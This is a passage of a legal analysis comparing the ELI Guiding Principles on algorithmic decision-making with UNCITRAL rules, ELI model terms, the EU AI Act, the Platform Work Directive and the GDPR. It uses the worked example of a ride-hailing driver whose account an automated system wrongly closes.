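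Like GP3, Article 7 separates attribution from liability. It also prevents a party from disowning an action merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL did not necessarily borrow from the ELI paper, since it had put the topic on its work programme in 2021, before the paper appeared. Both texts also build on UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which attributed a programmed system's messages to the person who programmed it or had it programmed.

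Under Article 8, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The rule covers programming errors, outside interference and the unpredictable behaviour of AI, but not a person's typing mistake. The article is optional for states because UNCITRAL generally considered existing law adequate and did not want to disturb national contract law. The parties can also exclude it.

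The commentary on GP3 requires the party using the software to prove that it took due care, whereas Article 8 depends on what the other party knew. Suppose a hotel's badly tested software offers rooms at one euro a night, and a travel agency notices the error and books 200. The hotel could hardly prove due care, but Article 8 would release it anyway because the agency knew of the error. If the software instead gave an unintended discount of 15% and the agency suspected nothing, Article 8 would not help the hotel, however careful it had been. The hotel would have to rely on the national law of mistake, as it would under GP3.

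Article 8 might have produced the result Mance wanted in the Quoine case. The borrowers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and a reasonable trader would have known that. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, and the article does not settle whether a firm should have known something that only a person watching the screen would have noticed. B2C2 could also have argued that the exchange's irreversibility clause excluded the article.

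### Consumers and their digital assistants

GP3 does not cover a consumer whose shopping assistant orders the wrong thing, because only someone acting in a professional or business capacity can be an operator. The ELI's Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts address this gap. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell was one of the four co-reporters, and the institute's fellows adopted the 25 articles on 15 April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). In *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), Twigg-Flesner, another co-reporter, had listed unexpected decisions among the big questions for the drafters.

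Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). A consumer who asks for more coffee and gets a 900-euro espresso machine would have a good case against attribution. Article 6 is meant to prevent such surprises by requiring suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to a purchase, or switch the assistant off. Treating consumers more leniently than operators makes sense because the supplier has far more control over how the assistant works.

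The seller of the espresso machine may see it differently, since the order looks like any other. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, doubted whether the rules were fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also thought some liability provisions might be too burdensome for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the legal certainty but warned that overly rigid obligations could hold back innovation.

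### The 2026 draft terms for businesses

Businesses need not wait for legislation if they can settle these matters by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for this purpose, which the ELI is developing with UNCITRAL. The text is a working draft, Version 7 of 28 May 2026, and the ELI's governing bodies have not approved it. That version was still on the institute's website on 24 August. The wording may change, as the project runs until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

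The draft contains three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a contract lets a manufacturer's purchasing system order up to 100 tonnes of steel at a time, and the manufacturer sets its own limit at 60. The definition chosen would affect three faulty orders as follows.

| Faulty order | Outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Contrary to the user's own settings |
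|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes at once | Unexpected | Probably unexpected | Unexpected |
| 90 tonnes at once | Not unexpected | Probably not unexpected | Unexpected |
| 60 tonnes every hour for a day | Not unexpected | Probably unexpected | Not unexpected, unless the user also set a target such as a stock level |

The contractual definition is the most predictable, but it does not cover a series of orders that are absurd only when taken together. The definition based on the user's settings favours the buyer, because the seller normally cannot see those settings. It also works only if the user can adjust the system, which a platform may not allow.

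Under the draft's basic rule, whoever uses a system bears the legal effects of its actions. The parties can choose among four ways of dealing with unexpected outcomes. The first frees the user from the outcome automatically, and the second does so only if the user gives prompt notice. The third requires the user to ask the other side to agree to a review. The fourth lets the user reject or accept the outcome, again with prompt notice. This fourth option is open to abuse. After a mistaken order for steel, the buyer can keep the steel if the price rises and reject the order if it falls. Requiring prompt notice reduces the problem, but in a fast market an hour may be long enough to profit.

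Apart from the version that requires a joint review, these clauses are more favourable to the user than GP3. They can release a careless business and, unlike Article 8, can do so even if the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake. That is easier to defend in a contract between businesses, which can negotiate over the risk, than in a general rule that also covers job applicants and policyholders. The draft also lets the parties make the release conditional on using an approved system. Under one of its options, a business that uses any other system is bound by whatever the system does, however unexpected, and must compensate the other side for its losses.

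## Tracing, explaining and supervising decisions, compared with the AI Act

Negotiated contract terms are of little use to a driver who has to accept an app's conditions. In her commentary on GP10, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes a transport platform that counts each driver's rides using data from the phone in the car. If a driver completes fewer than five rides in a week, the software immediately disables the account, and the platform treats this as grounds for dismissal. Suppose a driver completed five rides, but the phone lost its connection during the last one and the system counted four.

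### What the driver can find out

GP4 entitles the driver to know that software, not a manager, decides whether to close the account. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell compares this to the rule that advertising must be recognisable as advertising. People who know what they are dealing with can decide more freely, and can object where the law allows it. Because the platform uses the system regularly, it should tell drivers in a document by their first working day. A bank should notify a new loan applicant in its app and mention any automated credit score used in the decision. An operator can skip the notice where the automation is obvious, as with a complaints robot at a shop entrance, though what is obvious to most adults may not be obvious to a child.

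Disclosing the five-ride minimum is a matter of general transparency, which covers the criteria a system applies to everyone. The ELI paper has no separate principle on this, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell points to existing laws such as the GDPR and the Platform-to-Business Regulation. Such information doesn't help this driver, who knew about the minimum and believed they had met it.

Under GP5, the platform must be able to trace how the system reached this particular result, including which rides it counted, when the phone was offline and why the fifth ride is missing. A statement of reasons under GP6 then gives the driver grounds they can check and dispute, for instance that the platform recorded four completed rides that week and no end time for a fifth. A message that blamed only "low activity" would be too vague. According to the commentary, a dismissal needs fuller reasons than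 the removal of a post, where the platform can simply name the rule broken.

GP6 itself establishes only that complexity, opacity or unpredictability is no excuse for an unreasoned or arbitrary decision. Only the commentary adds a duty to give a statement of reasons, and it limits that duty to decisions with serious effects. Its example is a health insurer whose app predicts illness from applicants' social media activity. If rejected applicants ask for an explanation, the insurer can't reply that the app combines too many sources for anyone to give one.

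### Logging by design

Under GP5, the platform must be able to produce a trace for a closed account for an audit, for court proceedings or, "in certain circumstances", at the driver's request. It doesn't have to produce one for every account it closes. The commentary doesn't list the circumstances. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell justifies the limit by arguing that tracing every output would offset much of what automation saves.

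The limit means that an operator doesn't have to analyse every decision, but it still has to record them all, because nobody knows in advance which ones people will challenge. In her example, a tax authority has been using a fraud-detection system for several months when a group of taxpayers alleges that the system rates foreigners as higher risks. The authority must trace all the challenged decisions, which it can do only if it recorded the relevant data at the time. GP5 doesn't specify how long an operator must keep the records.

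*Logging by design* requires manufacturers to build the recording functions into the system before they sell it. The idea comes from the European Commission's 2019 expert group, which wanted logging only where it was proportionate, given the costs, the risks and the rules on data protection. The group also proposed that if the logs were missing, or the operator refused reasonable access to them, a court would presume that the facts they should have proved were true, unless the operator showed otherwise. An operator that had to pay as a result could recover the money from the manufacturer. The presumption would help the driver, who can hardly prove a lost connection without the platform's data. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell quotes the presumption in a footnote, but her own text adopts only the operator's claim against the manufacturer.

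Good logs don't always explain a decision. With a fixed rule such as the five-ride minimum, the recorded rides more or less explain the result. But if the platform used machine learning to score its drivers, it could store the input data, model version and score, and repeat the calculation exactly, yet nobody might be able to say why a particular driver scored badly. Repeating the calculation doesn't provide all of the "causes, steps, and concurring factors" that GP5 calls for.

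### Oversight, review and a human route

Under GP9 the platform supervises the system as a whole rather than checking every closure, which would defeat the purpose of automating. Suppose the software normally closes 50 accounts a week but closes 300 in the week after an app update, most of them belonging to drivers with the same phone model. Someone watching the totals would see a pattern that a clerk reviewing files one by one could easily miss, and could stop the closures. The operator decides how often to check and how many people to assign, in proportion to the risks, unless legislation is more specific. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell expects operators to take this seriously because they are bound by the system's decisions and may have to pay for the harm.

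A single wrong account closure will not show up in the totals, so this driver needs GP10, which requires operators to offer human review of selected decisions with important legal effects, irreversible consequences or a serious impact. The review starts when the driver asks for it and comes before any court action. The driver can then explain that the phone failed, the data were wrong or they were on leave. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell clearly thinks this dismissal should qualify. But where no law requires a review, the operator chooses which decisions can be reviewed and on what conditions. GP10 sets no deadline, does not require the reviewer to be independent and does not keep the account open during the review.

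GP8 covers people who can only deal with an automated system, even when it can't handle their problem. In one of the paper's examples, an insurance customer wants to report a change that should lower the premium, but the app's form offers only a few preset options and there is no other way to contact the insurer. The driver would be in the same position if the only appeal form listed "illness" and "holiday". In another example, a platform for digital art closes an account after repeated infringements and deletes all the user's work, which also locks the user out of the complaints procedure. Under GP8, a human alternative should be available. According to the commentary, people should also be able to challenge an irreversible decision before it takes effect. A platform can reopen a driver's account, but the driver may already have lost weeks of income.

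### What the AI Act gives the driver

The AI Act does not help this driver, because the Commission does not count a program that only applies a fixed rule as AI. The ELI principles still cover such a program.

The Act becomes relevant if the platform replaces the rule with a machine-learning model that scores drivers and closes the accounts of the worst-scoring ones. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically. The provider (Article 19) and the platform (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties are firmer than GP5, but Article 12 is meant for tracing how the system functions over time, and it doesn't expressly require that someone can reconstruct each decision.

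Article 13 requires the provider to give the platform instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. The driver doesn't receive these instructions, but a platform that doesn't understand its own model will struggle to give reasons. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can override or stop it and remain aware that they may trust its output too much. Article 26(2) requires the platform to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. GP9 has no such requirements.

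The AI Act's disclosure rules are in Articles 26 and 50. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*, paragraph 7). Paragraph 11 requires a similar notice to anyone about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions. Article 50 (Article 52 in the proposal that the ELI paper cites) applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, but it concerns chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and artificially generated content. It would help the driver only if a chatbot answered the complaint.

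Article 86 is the closest match to GP6. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. No article in the Act gives the driver a right to have a person review the decision.

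| Subject | ELI principle | AI Act, if a model scores the drivers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | GP5 | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for the platform | None | Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight | GP9 | Articles 14 and 26(2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of automated decisions | GP4 | Article 26(7) and (11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | GP4, if the chatbot decides something | Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
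| Explanation | GP6 | Article 86 | 2 August 2026, with little effect yet |
| Human review and human route | GP10 and GP8 | None | – |

All the 2027 dates in the table were originally 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date. Several member states had still not named all their supervisory authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

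Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 because the amending regulation doesn't postpone it, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027. On the most natural reading, if a model closes a driver's account in December 2026, the driver can't yet rely on Article 86. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private platform that introduces a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

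Once the duties apply, the Act will have the enforcement that the ELI principles lack. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the main high-risk duties, and the July amendments kept that limit, according to *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a guide by the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Anyone can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* explains, but neither a fine nor a complaint restores the driver's account.

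### Platform work, data protection and online platforms

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, is much more useful to the driver, and it goes further than the proposal available to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell when she wrote. Under the proposal, software could close the account and the driver could then ask for a review. Article 10(5) of the adopted directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This applies whether the platform's software uses simple rules or AI. The automatic closure in her example would therefore be unlawful, however good the platform's review procedure was.

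Article 11 (Article 8 in the proposal) also entitles the driver to a written statement of reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks; the proposal generally allowed one week. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, the driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

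Data protection law already gives the driver a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to learn the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result in their case. A company can't just hand over a complex formula, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. The driver would then learn that one more recorded ride would have kept the account open. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. In 2022 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell presented reasoned decisions as going beyond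 the GDPR's transparency rules. The judgment has narrowed that gap considerably for decisions about individuals, but a company refused a loan still can't rely on the judgment.

The Digital Services Act would not help this driver, because its duty to give reasons applies only when a platform objects to a user's content. The adopted Article 17 is broader than Article 15 of the proposal and covers demoted posts, suspended payments and closed accounts as well as removals. The platform must also disclose whether it used automated means. The commentary on GP6 treats disclosing the main criteria as sufficient for rankings, so the legislators went further than the ELI paper on demotion.

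### Rotenberg's case for a ban

Marc Rotenberg thinks some systems may be too opaque to meet these standards. In the European Law Institute's *ELI Newsletter* (2022), he connected GP5 and GP6 with *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the Court of Justice decided a month after the paper appeared. The case concerned a directive under which authorities screen air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court upheld a narrowed version of the directive but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that if the AI was opaque, it might be impossible to tell why the program had flagged a passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

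Rotenberg saw the same concern in GP6, and found GP5's distinction between transparency and traceability in the Advocate General's opinion in the case. He thinks the legal status of machine learning will remain unclear until its results are traceable. This view fits both his remark at the ELI's webinar that the principles may require bans and the *Universal Guidelines for AI*, a 2018 declaration he helped to draft, which requires institutions to shut down systems that people can no longer control.

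The parallel is good, but the ruling doesn't set a general ban on machine learning. The directive required "pre-determined" criteria, which a system that rewrites its criteria doesn't have. A transport platform isn't subject to that directive, but the argument about effective remedies applies to it more readily. If a platform can't explain why its model dismissed a driver, it can't comply with GP6, and the sensible conclusion is that it shouldn't use the model for dismissals. It could still use the same model to predict how many cars it will need on Friday night. Traceability doesn't guarantee fairness, since the wrong driver lost a job under the five-ride rule even though the rule is transparent.

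### Do human supervisors catch mistakes?

Both the ELI principles and EU law rely heavily on people correcting machines, but there is good evidence that people often don't. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

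The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, is also sceptical. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) is about human oversight, and according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the EDPS considers it unrealistic and risky to expect people to catch every error. Stress, information overload and badly designed screens can make errors easier to miss.

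Human review sometimes works better. In *Ligue des droits humains* the Court noted that officials checking automated matches individually had rejected at least five out of six in 2018 and 2019. They had to examine every match before anyone acted on it. This shows that people can overrule a machine when that is their job, though the figure doesn't measure how many wrong matches they let through.

GP9 partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't depend on someone spotting the error in each file. A bank that compares its approval rates for men and women across thousands of applications can find a bias that none of its loan officers would notice in a single case. The comparison only helps if someone looks for the right thing and has the power to act on it. Levitina (2024) finds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that even those two laws pay too little attention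 to the quality of oversight. The criticism applies more strongly to GP9, which doesn't mention training or authority. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive is better because it gives supervisors the authority to override decisions and protects them from dismissal for doing their job.

The objection applies more strongly to human review under GP10 and to the directive's rule that a person must close the account. A manager with 300 closures to confirm in a morning will probably confirm them all. A reviewer who only rechecks the ride count will still find four rides, so the review protects the driver best when it brings in facts the system never had, such as a phone company's record of the lost connection.
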